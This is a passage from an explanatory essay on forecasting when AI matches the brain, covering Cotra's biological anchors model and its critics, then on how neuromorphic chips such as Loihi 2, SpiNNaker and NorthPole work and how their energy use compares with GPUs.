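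Kurzweil acknowledged in Edge's *The Singularity* that the software was more controversial than the hardware. In a 2011 essay, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that faster hardware would not produce human-level software by itself, and that such software would require a deep scientific understanding of how people think. They argued that this understanding doesn't grow exponentially, because the more closely scientists study the brain, the more special cases they find and the more expertise each further step takes. They called this the "complexity brake".

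Kurzweil replied that the genome is too small to specify such a complicated design. Moravec and Bostrom had made versions of this argument in 1998. A human has 100 billion neurons, but the genome contains only a few billion bits, so most of the brain's detailed wiring must come from growth and learning. Bostrom cited an experiment in which researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, and that area became sensitive to visual features. If the cortex is general-purpose to begin with, engineers may need only its learning rules and a rough initial layout.

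The complexity brake seems real in neuroscience. Bostrom's guess that researchers would know the brain's basic principles by about 2012 was much too optimistic. Allen and Greaves were right that hardware wasn't enough, but wrong that AI developers would first have to work out how people think. Developers instead trained large networks on huge amounts of data, using backpropagation, a method of adjusting a network's connections to reduce its errors. Bostrom had dismissed this method as biologically unrealistic and hard to scale beyond a few thousand neurons.

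### From running a brain to training one

If developers have to train the software, a forecast must account for the cost of training as well as the speed of a brain. Moravec had imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would train programs for robots to copy, but he left this training out of his forecast. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) made training central to its forecast.

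TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, the method starts from the brain's computation, estimates how much it would take to train a comparable network, and then asks when someone could afford that. Nobody knows the training requirement, so Cotra used six "anchors", which Epoch AI has summarised:

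| Anchor | What it assumes about training |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes as much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 |
| Evolution | It takes as much as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons |
| Genome | The model has about as many parameters (learned numbers) as the human genome has bytes |
| Neural network, short horizon | The model resembles today's networks, scaled up to a brain, and gets useful feedback quickly |
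| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, but feedback takes longer |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, but feedback may take years |

The lifetime anchor, the simplest, counts the operations a brain performs in 32 years. That is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does about 10^24 operations. Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much. Modern AI systems clearly need more computation to learn than people do, which is one reason to prefer the neural network anchors, the ones Cotra gave the most weight.

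They use the formula

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the amount of work a person would do in a second. Cotra took 10^15 for the brain and multiplied it by ten to allow for artificial networks being less sophisticated. $P$ is the number of parameters, which Cotra put at about 3 × 10^14, based on the ratio of parameters to computation in existing networks. This is close to the number of synapses in a brain. $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model.

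$H$, the horizon, is how many subjective seconds a model must run before it is clear whether a change has made it better or worse. The horizon is very short for a model learning grammar, which can be scored on the next word, but might be years for a model learning to run a company. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty.

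The median requirement is between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, even the lower figure amounts to 10^15 subjective seconds of training, or more than 30 million years.

To get a date, we also need to know how fast "effective compute" is growing. This is training compute multiplied by algorithmic progress, since better methods reduce the computation required. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. If a transformative model needs 10^35, near the middle of the range, the gap is a factor of 10^12. Cotra's assumptions imply that effective compute grows about 3.6-fold a year, so the wait is

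$$t = \frac{\ln 10^{12}}{\ln 3.6} = \frac{27.6}{1.28} \approx 22 \text{ years}$$

which gives a date of about 2042. Cotra's full model mixes all six anchors and lets spending growth slow down eventually, so its median was later. As Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalls, the original report gave a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

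### Why Cotra's forecast now looks too late

By 2026 few forecasters still expected to wait until 2050. That February, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, examined where Cotra's model had gone wrong, drawing on John Crox's comparison of its inputs with Epoch AI's data and projections. Cotra had predicted the growth in spending and in computing per dollar fairly well, but had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, when they had been improving about threefold. Effective compute was therefore growing 10.7-fold a year.

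The same calculation with both growth rates shows how much this matters:

| Training requirement | Date at 3.6-fold a year | Date at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^31 FLOP | 2034 | 2028 |
| 10^35 FLOP | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10^38 FLOP | 2047 | 2035 |

Correcting the growth rate moves the middle date ten years earlier, about as much as cutting the requirement by a factor of 300,000 would. Crox put the new numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which includes AI speeding up its own development, and got 2030.

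Cotra based the rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear benchmark. Later research suggested that methods instead improve faster on hard problems, where researchers haven't yet found the easy gains. Cotra had acknowledged that this part of the model had received the least attention.

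Some critics had noticed the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the elaborate model depended on only one or two inputs, chiefly the continuation of Moore's law, and remarked in passing that the algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that 2025 to 2040 was the most likely period. Hobbhahn also thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed numbers for key growth rates that were very uncertain.

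A less charitable explanation is that Cotra's conclusion had to sound reasonable. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that if the algorithmic figure had been right, another input would have changed to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that Cotra had little choice of data. The commenter pointed out that Cotra had found several other reasons to shorten the forecast in the 2022 update, which moved the median to about 2040, so there had been room for judgement. Outsiders cannot settle this, but the concern applies to any model with so many adjustable inputs.

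### Do biological anchors constrain the date at all?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more basic objection in 2021. He argued that the computation needed to build an intelligent machine depends on what its builders know. They might need far less than a brain uses if they have the right ideas, but no amount would be enough without them. Evolution and engineers solve problems so differently that the resources one uses tell us little about what the other needs. A forecaster in 1900, for example, couldn't have used a bird's energy consumption to predict when the aeroplane would be invented.

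On this view, averaging several anchors doesn't help either if none of them is connected to the answer. Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's date was too late, because if existing methods weren't going to succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the method on the blog Cold Takes, drawing conclusions that don't need precise estimates. Karnofsky wrote that AI models would soon be comparable in size to the brain for the first time, and that even some of the extreme training requirements would probably become affordable this century. This makes the anchors a rough guide to when AI becomes feasible, but doesn't rule out an earlier breakthrough.

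Astral Codex Ten judges the record mixed. AI has improved smoothly with effective compute, much as Cotra assumed, and the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared. But Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late an estimate. The strange anchors mattered little because the high and low ones cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible anchor would barely have changed the result.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* rejects this defence. Rough estimates work when each input is off by a modest amount. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the result is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. But if one input has nothing to do with the answer, the error has no limit. More than 90 percent of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms, which the essay takes as a sign that the method was no longer grounded in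 reality. It also argues that the kind of shift Yudkowsky expected occurred around 2024, when developers found that models do better if they use more computation on each answer. A commenter replied that this gain is limited, since long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against the anchors themselves. The corrected model gives a plausible date, but many other training requirements would too, because with growth of 10.7-fold a year, changing the requirement a thousandfold moves the date by only three years. The plausible date is therefore weak evidence that the brain was the right place to start. It is better evidence for Cotra's other main assumption, that progress would follow effective compute.

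Cotra's recent forecasts don't start from the brain. Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicted that the best models would manage 24-hour software tasks half the time by the end of the year, and gave a 10 percent chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by then. A month later a new model had reached about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on the same blog, raised the guess to more than 100 hours. In November METR reported up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

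The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also uses METR's measurements. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. His reasons included newly tested models and a revised version of METR's measure, but no new estimate of the brain.

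## How do brain-inspired chips work?

Engineers who build neuromorphic hardware copy parts of how the brain works, mostly to save energy. Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra instead used the brain to estimate how much computation a machine needs.

### Carver Mead's transistors

The field began in the 1980s with Carver Mead, a chip designer at the California Institute of Technology. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*, Mead (1990) worked out where a computer's energy goes. A microprocessor of the time used about 10^-7 joules per operation, but switching one transistor took only about 10^-13, a million times less. Wires accounted for a factor of 100, because charging them took far more energy than charging the transistors. The remaining factor of 10,000 was the number of transistors a digital chip switched per operation.

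Keeping data close to where the chip uses it would save much of the energy lost in wires. To save the rest, Mead proposed computing with the transistor's own physics instead of building arithmetic out of on-off switches. Below its normal switching voltage, a transistor passes a small current that grows exponentially with voltage, as the current through a nerve membrane does. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, so addition needs no extra circuit. A capacitor can then accumulate the charge, much as a neuron's membrane does.

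Misha Mahowald, Mead's student, used these effects to build a silicon retina. Resistors link each pixel to six neighbours, and the network's voltages settle at a local average of the brightness. Each pixel outputs the difference between its own brightness and that average. This brings out edges, which took Moravec's programs about 100 calculations per patch.

Mead thought the brain was a billion times as efficient as the chips of 1990, and that digital chips could improve only another hundredfold. Both figures now look wrong. He assumed that each synapse receives ten spikes a second and that the brain uses only a few watts. If the brain uses 20 watts and its synapses receive a total of 10^15 spikes a second, Carlsmith's highest figure, it would have been about five million times as efficient as those chips. Digital chips have also improved far more than Mead expected. An H100 at peak uses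 about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation, less than a hundred-thousandth of what Mead's microprocessor used, though the H100 figure is for operations on 16-bit numbers.

Mead's point about wires has held up better. Mead (2022) reports in *Neuromorphic Engineering* that digital chips designed to keep data local have cut the power needed for an operation by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

The word "neuromorphic" has broadened since Mead introduced it. *Neuromorphic engineering*, a set of slides from 1999, objected to equating it with analogue circuits, which compute with continuously varying voltages and currents. According to the slides, the original definition also covered systems that resemble nervous systems only in how they represent information. Many neuromorphic chips are now fully digital. Engineers must redesign analogue circuits for each new manufacturing process, and the circuits become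 more sensitive to noise as they shrink, according to Yousefzadeh (2025) in *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays*. *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators* (2025) notes that people also apply the term to in-memory computing, which does arithmetic in the devices that store the data.

### A neuron that leaks, adds and fires

Most neuromorphic chips run spiking neural networks, whose units signal by spikes. The usual unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the kind in the fruit fly model. Its voltage at time step $t$ is

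$$V_t = \lambda V_{t-1} + \sum_j w_j \, s_j(t)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the fraction of the voltage that remains after one step of leaking, $w_j$ is the strength of input $j$, and $s_j(t)$ is 1 if that input spikes and 0 if it doesn't. If the voltage exceeds a threshold, here 1, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to 0.

Suppose a neuron keeps 80 percent of its voltage at each step and has three inputs. Inputs A and B raise the voltage by 0.6 and 0.5, and input C lowers it by 0.3.

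| Step | Input that spikes | Voltage left after leaking | Change | New voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | +0.6 | 0.60 |
| 2 | None | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 3 | C | 0.38 | −0.3 | 0.08 |
| 4 | A | 0.07 | +0.6 | 0.67 |
| 5 | B | 0.53 | +0.5 | 1.03: fires, then resets to 0 |

If B had spiked one step later, the voltage would have reached only 0.93 and the neuron would not have fired. Whether the neuron fires therefore depends on when spikes arrive as well as how many.

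Although each neuron is very simple, a network of them can perform many computations. Hundrieser, Tuchel and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Universal Representation Property of Spiking Neural Networks* that such networks can exactly reproduce a broad class of rules for turning input spikes into output spikes, provided the output depends only on a limited stretch of the past. But with two or more inputs, the number of neurons needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs and the length of that stretch.

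### What engineers borrow from the brain

**Event-driven chips compute only when a spike arrives.** In the example, nothing arrives at step 2, so the chip can skip that step and apply two steps of leaking when the next spike comes. If only a tenth of the inputs to a layer spike, the chip does roughly a tenth of the additions. Because a spike is always worth 1, the chip also avoids multiplication and just adds the synapse's strength to the voltage.

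Sending a spike is more complicated on a chip than in a brain. A neuron in the brain has its own output fibre, but neurons on a chip share wires. As Yousefzadeh explains, each spike has to travel as a small packet of data that identifies the neuron it came from. The packets and the tables for routing them use energy and memory. In NeuronFlow, a commercial design, the routing tables fill about a quarter of the memory.

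Neuromorphic chips address the memory wall by keeping memory beside computation. Fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip takes at least 1,300 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), according to Patel and Singh. A small memory next to the processor can supply the same 64 bits for about 0.6 picojoules, based on figures for a newer manufacturing process in *Comparison of Artificial and Spiking Neural Networks on Digital Hardware* (Davidson and Furber, 2021). That is about 2,000 times less energy, but on-chip memory takes up a lot of space. It already dominates the area of the processor cores that Westerink, Sohail and colleagues (2026) designed for *The Sparsity Tax*. A large network therefore has to spread over many chips.

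The cores of a brain-inspired chip work in parallel. Each core handles its own group of neurons and responds to packets as they arrive, without waiting for a global clock signal. The circuits inside a core may still have a clock. Idle cores can use very little power. Kudithipudi and colleagues point out that parallelism isn't unique to neuromorphic machines, since supercomputers depend on it too.

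Backpropagation trains a network by sending errors back through every layer, which takes a lot of memory and data movement. A local learning rule changes a synapse using only information available at that synapse. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, for example, a synapse grows stronger if its input spikes just before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if the input spikes just afterwards. A chip that learns this way could adapt while in use without sending data to a data centre. Most neuromorphic chips, however, run networks that developers have already trained on conventional hardware, according to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025).

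### When do spikes save energy?

A spike is cheaper to process than an ordinary number, but a network may need several spikes to convey the same number. Davidson and Furber compared the costs using energy estimates for a digital neuromorphic chip. Let $E$ be the energy of one addition, about 60 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). For each connection, an ordinary network reads the receiving neuron's running total, multiplies the input by the weight, adds the result and writes the new total back:

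$$5E + 5E + E + E = 12E \approx 720 \text{ femtojoules}$$

A spiking network skips the multiplication, so the cost is $7E$, or about 420 femtojoules, but it pays this for every spike.

Take a layer in which 1,000 inputs each connect to 1,000 neurons, for a million connections. The ordinary layer uses the same energy every time, while the event-driven layer's energy depends on how active it is:

| Average spikes per input | Ordinary layer (microjoules) | Event-driven layer (microjoules) |
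|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 1.7 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 1.26 |

The event-driven layer uses less than an eighth of the energy at 0.2 spikes per input, but 75 percent more at three spikes. It stops saving energy at 12/7, or about 1.7, spikes per input.

Even this threshold is too high. Davidson and Furber set the energy of a write at $E$, although they assumed a write uses about as much energy as a read, which is $5E$. They also left the energy used to fetch weights out of the final ratio. Correcting the write energy and adding $5E$ per weight lowers the threshold to 21/16, or about 1.3 spikes.

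More importantly, ordinary networks contain many zeros too, and a well-designed chip can skip them. If 80 percent of the inputs to the ordinary layer are zero, its energy use falls to 0.14 microjoules. The event-driven layer then uses less energy only if it needs fewer than about 0.34 spikes per input, even at the original energy per operation.

Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, did a more complete version of this calculation. They paired each spiking network with an ordinary one that can represent the same values. A neuron that runs for $T$ steps can fire from 0 to $T$ times, so its spike count has $T+1$ possible values. An ordinary network can store that count in $\log_2(T+1)$ bits, rounded up, so five steps correspond to a 3-bit number. *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* (2023)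 instead matched $T$ steps to $T$ bits, which raises the ordinary network's estimated energy use.

Yan and colleagues also counted the energy of moving data between cores, and assumed that 80 percent of the ordinary network's values were zero. These are the highest activity levels at which the spiking network still wins:

| Time steps | Share of steps in which an average input may spike | Spikes per input |
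|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 8.2% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5.7% | 0.29 |

In each case the limit is about one spike for every three or four inputs. Yan and colleagues describe a typical spiking network as one that runs for four steps, with each input spiking in 10 percent of them on average. That is 0.4 spikes per input, which is over the limit.

The limit depends mainly on the energy needed to send spikes. Based on published figures for Intel's original Loihi chip, Yan and colleagues assumed that a spike takes 3 picojoules per bit to reach the next core, twelve times the energy needed to send a steady stream of ordinary data. Under that assumption, the spiking version used less energy in only one of 12 image-recognition comparisons, but it used less in all 12 when spikes took no more energy to send than ordinary data. Raising or lowering the energy assumed for moving data by half shifts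 the 5.7 percent threshold to anywhere between 3.4 and 10.8 percent.

These results come from a model of energy use, not from measurements on a finished chip. The model also ignores the energy used to schedule events, an omission that probably favours spikes. Two other critical studies, *Are SNNs Truly Energy-efficient?* (2023) and *Sustainable AI* (2025), agree on the main point that counting only arithmetic operations is misleading because it leaves out the energy used by memory.

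Spiking networks can still use less energy than ordinary ones in at least two situations. The first is when the timing of spikes carries the information. When each neuron fires at most once and an earlier spike stands for a larger number, the spiking network uses less energy in seven of Yan and colleagues' 12 comparisons. The second is when the data arrive as a stream. A spiking network goes over a still picture several times to classify it, while an ordinary network needs only one pass. With speech, an ordinary network also has to process each new moment of sound, so the single-step threshold of about 30 percent is the better guide. The neurons in *A surrogate gradient spiking baseline for speech command recognition* fired in only about 10 percent of steps.

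### Five ways to build one

| Design | What does the computing | Where the weights are | Spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-2 | Analogue neuron circuits | In the synapse circuits | Yes |
| SpiNNaker | Software on small processors | In memory on or next to the chip | Yes |
| Loihi 2 | Specialised digital cores | In each core | Yes |
| NorthPole | Digital arithmetic units | In each core | No |
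| Memristor array | Currents through the memory itself | In the memory devices | Optional |

**BrainScaleS-2**, from Heidelberg University, is closest to Mead's original idea. Each neuron is a physical circuit whose voltage obeys roughly the same equations as a biological neuron's. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that such circuits are appealing because two basic analogue components can smooth a signal over time, a job that takes dozens of digital logic blocks. The spikes between neurons remain digital, which protects them from noise.

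The circuits run about a thousand times faster than biology. The time a neuron takes to leak its charge is its capacitance divided by its conductance. Capacitors on a chip are so small that this time is microseconds instead of milliseconds. The chip can simulate a day of network activity in about 86 seconds, which is useful for studying slow learning. However, the circuits can't easily slow down to work in real time with a robot or a microphone. No two analogue circuits are exactly alike, so users have to calibrate them or let learning compensate for the differences. Small processors on the chip use spike timing measured at the synapses to adjust the weights, following a learning rule that researchers can program.

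**SpiNNaker**, from the University of Manchester, uses a million small ARM processors of the kind found in mobile devices. Each one runs a program that updates many neurons in turn, which works because electronic circuits are much faster than biological neurons. When a packet arrives, the processor looks up the connections from the neuron that sent it and adds each connection's weight to the voltage of the neuron it leads to. The routers copy a packet only where its routes divide, so a neuron with targets on many chips doesn't need to send a separate packet to each.

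Researchers can run almost any neuron model or learning rule on SpiNNaker by changing the software, but every update takes many instructions, which use energy. SENECA, a research chip, also began with general-purpose processors. Yousefzadeh and colleagues found that these processors used the most energy, while the links between them used little. Yan and colleagues found the opposite because they modelled specialised circuits, which use almost no energy reading instructions. SpiNNaker2, the next version of SpiNNaker, adds specialised circuits for common operations.

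**Loihi 2** has digital circuits that update its neurons. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes how the chip saves work by skipping silent neurons and missing connections, and by sending packets between cores only for non-zero values. Each spike can carry a whole number instead of being just a pulse, which makes spikes more like the values in an ordinary neural network. The chip also has circuits for local learning rules.

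Skipping missing connections saves a limited amount of work, because the chip has to store and read a record of which connections exist. Westerink and colleagues call this overhead the "sparsity tax". In their designs, cores whose arithmetic units work in lockstep barely sped up when the researchers removed connections. Cores with more independent units became much faster, but still by less than the share of connections removed.

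**NorthPole**, which IBM released in 2023, runs ordinary neural networks without spikes. It uses low-precision numbers and follows a fixed schedule instead of waiting for events. The main idea it takes from the brain is to give each core its own memory. A network that fits in this memory can run without fetching weights from outside the chip. But the chip has only 224 megabytes of memory in total, so an 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight would need about 20 chips.

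**Memristor arrays** go further and do the arithmetic in the memory itself. A memristor is a device whose electrical conductance can be set and then stays put, so the conductance can serve as a weight. Engineers arrange the devices in a grid, apply a voltage $V_i$ to each row, and measure the current from each column. The current through a device is its conductance $G_{ij}$ times the voltage, and the currents in a column add up:

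$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

This is the weighted sum that a neural network needs. For example, with 0.1 volts across a conductance of 2 microsiemens and 0.2 volts across 5 microsiemens, the column carries $0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2$ microamps. The whole grid computes at once, and *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) notes that the grid needs no clock.

The result is approximate because conductances vary between devices and drift over time. Most designs also have to convert the currents back into digital numbers, and the converters can use up much of the saving. An array can process spikes or ordinary values.

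NorthPole keeps some of the brain's principles and drops others. Kudithipudi and colleagues, who support the neuromorphic approach, say that its features "do not offer a magical solution" and that conventional engineering could arrive at the same improvements, but they argue that copying evolution's solutions is quicker. Mainstream AI has already moved some way toward brain-like designs. Simeone (2026), in *Modern Neuromorphic AI*, points to large language models that pass values of only 4 bits between their layers, close to the single bit of a spike.

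### Why spiking networks are hard to train

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the output, but in a spiking network such a change usually has no effect.

In the earlier example, input B arrives one step late and the neuron's voltage peaks at 0.93. Raising B's weight from 0.5 to 0.55 lifts the peak to 0.98. The neuron still doesn't fire, so the output is the same and the gradient is zero. Exactly at the threshold, the output jumps from 0 to 1 and the gradient is infinite. The training program can't use either value to work out how to improve the weight.

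**Surrogate gradients** get round this by using a false slope. The network still produces real spikes when it runs, but the training program pretends that the output $S$ changes smoothly with the voltage. One common choice is

$$\frac{dS}{dV} \approx \frac{1}{(1 + 10\,|V - 1|)^2}$$

At a voltage of 0.93 this gives about 0.35, and at 0.2 it gives about 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on neurons that nearly fired or only just fired. The method works well in practice, although the slope isn't the true one. But it takes a lot of memory and computing time, because the program has to store the voltages at every time step and work backwards through them. Yousefzadeh describes training spiking networks on GPUs as extremely slow.

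**Conversion** avoids the problem by training an ordinary network and then replacing its values with firing rates. A value of 0.6 becomes three spikes in five steps. Yan and colleagues converted VGG16, an image classifier, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories:

| Time steps | Accuracy of spiking network | Share of steps with a spike | Energy relative to matching ordinary network |
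|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.1% | 5.5% | 0.99 times |
| 5 | 91.8% | 7.1% | 1.41 times |
| 7 | 93.1% | 8.2% | 2.24 times |

The spiking networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were converted from. But they needed at least four or five steps for good accuracy, and by then they no longer saved energy. A spiking version of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, did even worse on energy, using 3.8 times as much as the ordinary version at 15 steps. Conversion is the easiest way to get an accurate spiking network, but the result tends to save little energy.

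Local learning rules suit the hardware best because they need no gradient from the rest of the network. In 2021, Davidson and Furber wrote that industry had been slow to adopt spiking networks partly because no learning rule for them was yet as robust as backpropagation.

### What the chips leave out

Most of these chips reduce a neuron to a voltage, a leak and a threshold. They usually leave out the electrical activity in dendrites, although BrainScaleS-2 and Loihi 2 can link several units to imitate a dendrite's branches. Hundrieser and colleagues' neuron model also omits the short rest a real neuron needs after each spike. Few chips include glia or electrical synapses. Some learning rules broadcast a reward signal to many synapses, a crude substitute for the many chemicals that adjust whole circuits in the brain.

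The chips also have fewer connections than their neuron counts suggest. A Loihi 2 chip supports up to 1 million neurons and 120 million synapses, or 120 synapses per neuron when every neuron is in use, according to *Neuromorphic-based metaheuristics* (2025). SpiNNaker2 has about 1,000 per neuron, at the low end of estimates for the human brain.

A brain also grows new connections and removes old ones. A chip can't grow wires after it is made, but software can imitate new connections by changing the chip's routing tables, if there is enough memory. A chip can be efficient without any of these features, but researchers who wanted to emulate a brain on one would have to add whichever of them turn out to matter.

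## How far have brain-inspired machines got?

In 2014, IBM's TrueNorth chip had 1 million artificial neurons. Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab unveiled in 2025, has more than 2 billion. Most of that growth came from putting more chips into one machine. Intel built its Hala Point system from 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, each with about a million neurons, as many as TrueNorth. Darwin Monkey has 960 chips that support up to 2.35 million neurons each, according to Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*.

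| System | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, one chip (2014) | 1 million | 256 million | About 0.07 W | Research chip |
| Hala Point (2024) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Up to 2,600 W | Running, research prototype |
| SpiNNaker2 at Sandia (2025) | 175 million | Not published | Not published | Running |
| Darwin Monkey (2025) | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 2,000 W | Running |
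| SpiNNaker2 in Dresden | Up to 5 billion | Not published | Not published | Under construction in 2024 |
| Largest SpiNNaker2 on offer | About 10 billion | Not published | Not published | Advertised for sale in 2024 |

eeNews Europe reports the plans for SpiNNaker2 in *World's largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons*. SpiNNcloud, the company behind the plans, expects 1,000 neurons on each of the machine's small processors. Western Sydney University announced another large machine, DeepSouth, in December 2023. It was designed to perform 228 trillion synaptic operations a second, but nobody has published a benchmark to match that figure. Intel hasn't announced a successor to Loihi 2, which dates from 2021 and is still the newest chip on the company's research page, *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*.

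### Why neuron counts mislead

Live Science compares Darwin Monkey to a macaque's brain, and Intel compares Hala Point's neuron capacity to an owl's. The comparisons leave out connections. Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50, while a human brain has at least 1,000. The table uses the usual estimates for a human brain:

| System | Share of a human brain's neurons | Share of its synapses |
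|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1/75 | 1/780 |
| Darwin Monkey | 1/43 | 1/1,000 |

Even these shares are generous, because a real nervous system can fill the chips long before it uses up their neurons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab* describes fitting the fruit fly's connectome onto 12 Loihi 2 chips. The fly has roughly 1 percent of the neurons those chips can nominally hold and about 4 percent of the synapses. One difficulty was the chip's limited memory for connections into and out of each neuron. At the same density, Hala Point would hold 96 fly brains, or 13 million neurons instead of 1.15 billion.

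Speed is much less of a problem. Hala Point can process 380 trillion synapses a second, and under Carlsmith's assumptions a human brain's synapses receive between 10 trillion and 1,000 trillion spikes a second. Hala Point has far fewer synapses than a brain, but it reaches that rate by using each one about 3,000 times a second, while a brain uses each of its synapses about once a second or less.

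Enough Hala Points to hold 100 trillion synapses would draw about 2 megawatts at full power, compared with 875 kilowatts for enough H100s. But an H100 can read through its whole memory only about 42 times a second, so Hala Point performs roughly 30 times as many synaptic operations per joule. Neuromorphic chips need more power to hold a given number of synapses but less energy for each operation, so their advantage is smallest for a brain, which has many synapses and uses each one rarely.

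### One piece of cortex on many machines

The most careful comparison of brain-inspired machines with ordinary chips uses a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of the cortex's surface. The model has about 77,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 300 million synapses, or nearly 3,900 per neuron. Researchers published it in 2014 for use in neuroscience, and it became a standard test because nobody could run it quickly. A machine passes if the statistics of its spikes match reference data. Researchers then measure its speed and its energy use per synaptic event (one spike arriving at one synapse).

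The table gives the best-known results. A speed of 2 means the machine simulates two seconds of activity in one second. Several of the machines use FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture.

| Year | Hardware | Speed (1 = real time) | Nanojoules per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 Intel processors | 0.41 | 9,900 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker (neuromorphic) | 0.05 | 4,400 |
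| 2018 | One Nvidia V100 GPU | 0.54 | 470 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker (neuromorphic) | 1 | 600 |
| 2022 | Four AMD processors | 1.9 | 480 |
| 2022 | 345 FPGAs | 4 | 284 |
| 2023 | One Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 3.7 | 74 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 20 | 48 |
| 2024 | One FPGA | 1.3 | 21 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore IPUs | 22.7 | 13 |

The results up to 2023 come from *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), a review by many of the competitors. The last two come from *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (Lindqvist and Podobas, 2024) and *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026).

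In 2018, James Knight and Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex ran the model on one GPU ten times as fast as SpiNNaker had, using about a ninth of the energy per event. SpiNNaker's designers had planned for updates every millisecond, but the model needs one every tenth of a millisecond. Earlier tests had put SpiNNaker's energy use at 20 to 110 nanojoules per event, according to *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019), so it used at least 40 times as much on this realistic workload. A year later, the same chips ran the model in real time. The team had doubled the number of circuit boards, but most of the twentyfold speedup came from reorganising how the processors shared the work.

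The current record belongs to the IPU, a chip that the British company Graphcore sold for ordinary machine learning. Each of its cores has its own memory, as in a neuromorphic chip, but the IPU has no special circuits for spikes. Schöfmann and colleagues arranged the model so that each core stores only the synapses running from one group of neurons to another, which reduces the searching when a spike arrives. When they doubled the number of IPUs to eight, the speed fell to 15.6 times real time, because communication between chips took more time than the extra processors saved.

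GPUs have a similar problem. The program that set the GPU record starts four separate jobs on the chip for every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. Each job takes at least 2.5 microseconds to start, so the starting delays alone add up to

$$4 \times 2.5 = 10 \text{ microseconds per } 100 \text{ microseconds simulated}$$

Even with infinitely fast arithmetic, such a program couldn't run at more than about ten times real time. Neuroscientists would like a hundred times real time, to study learning that takes hours or days.

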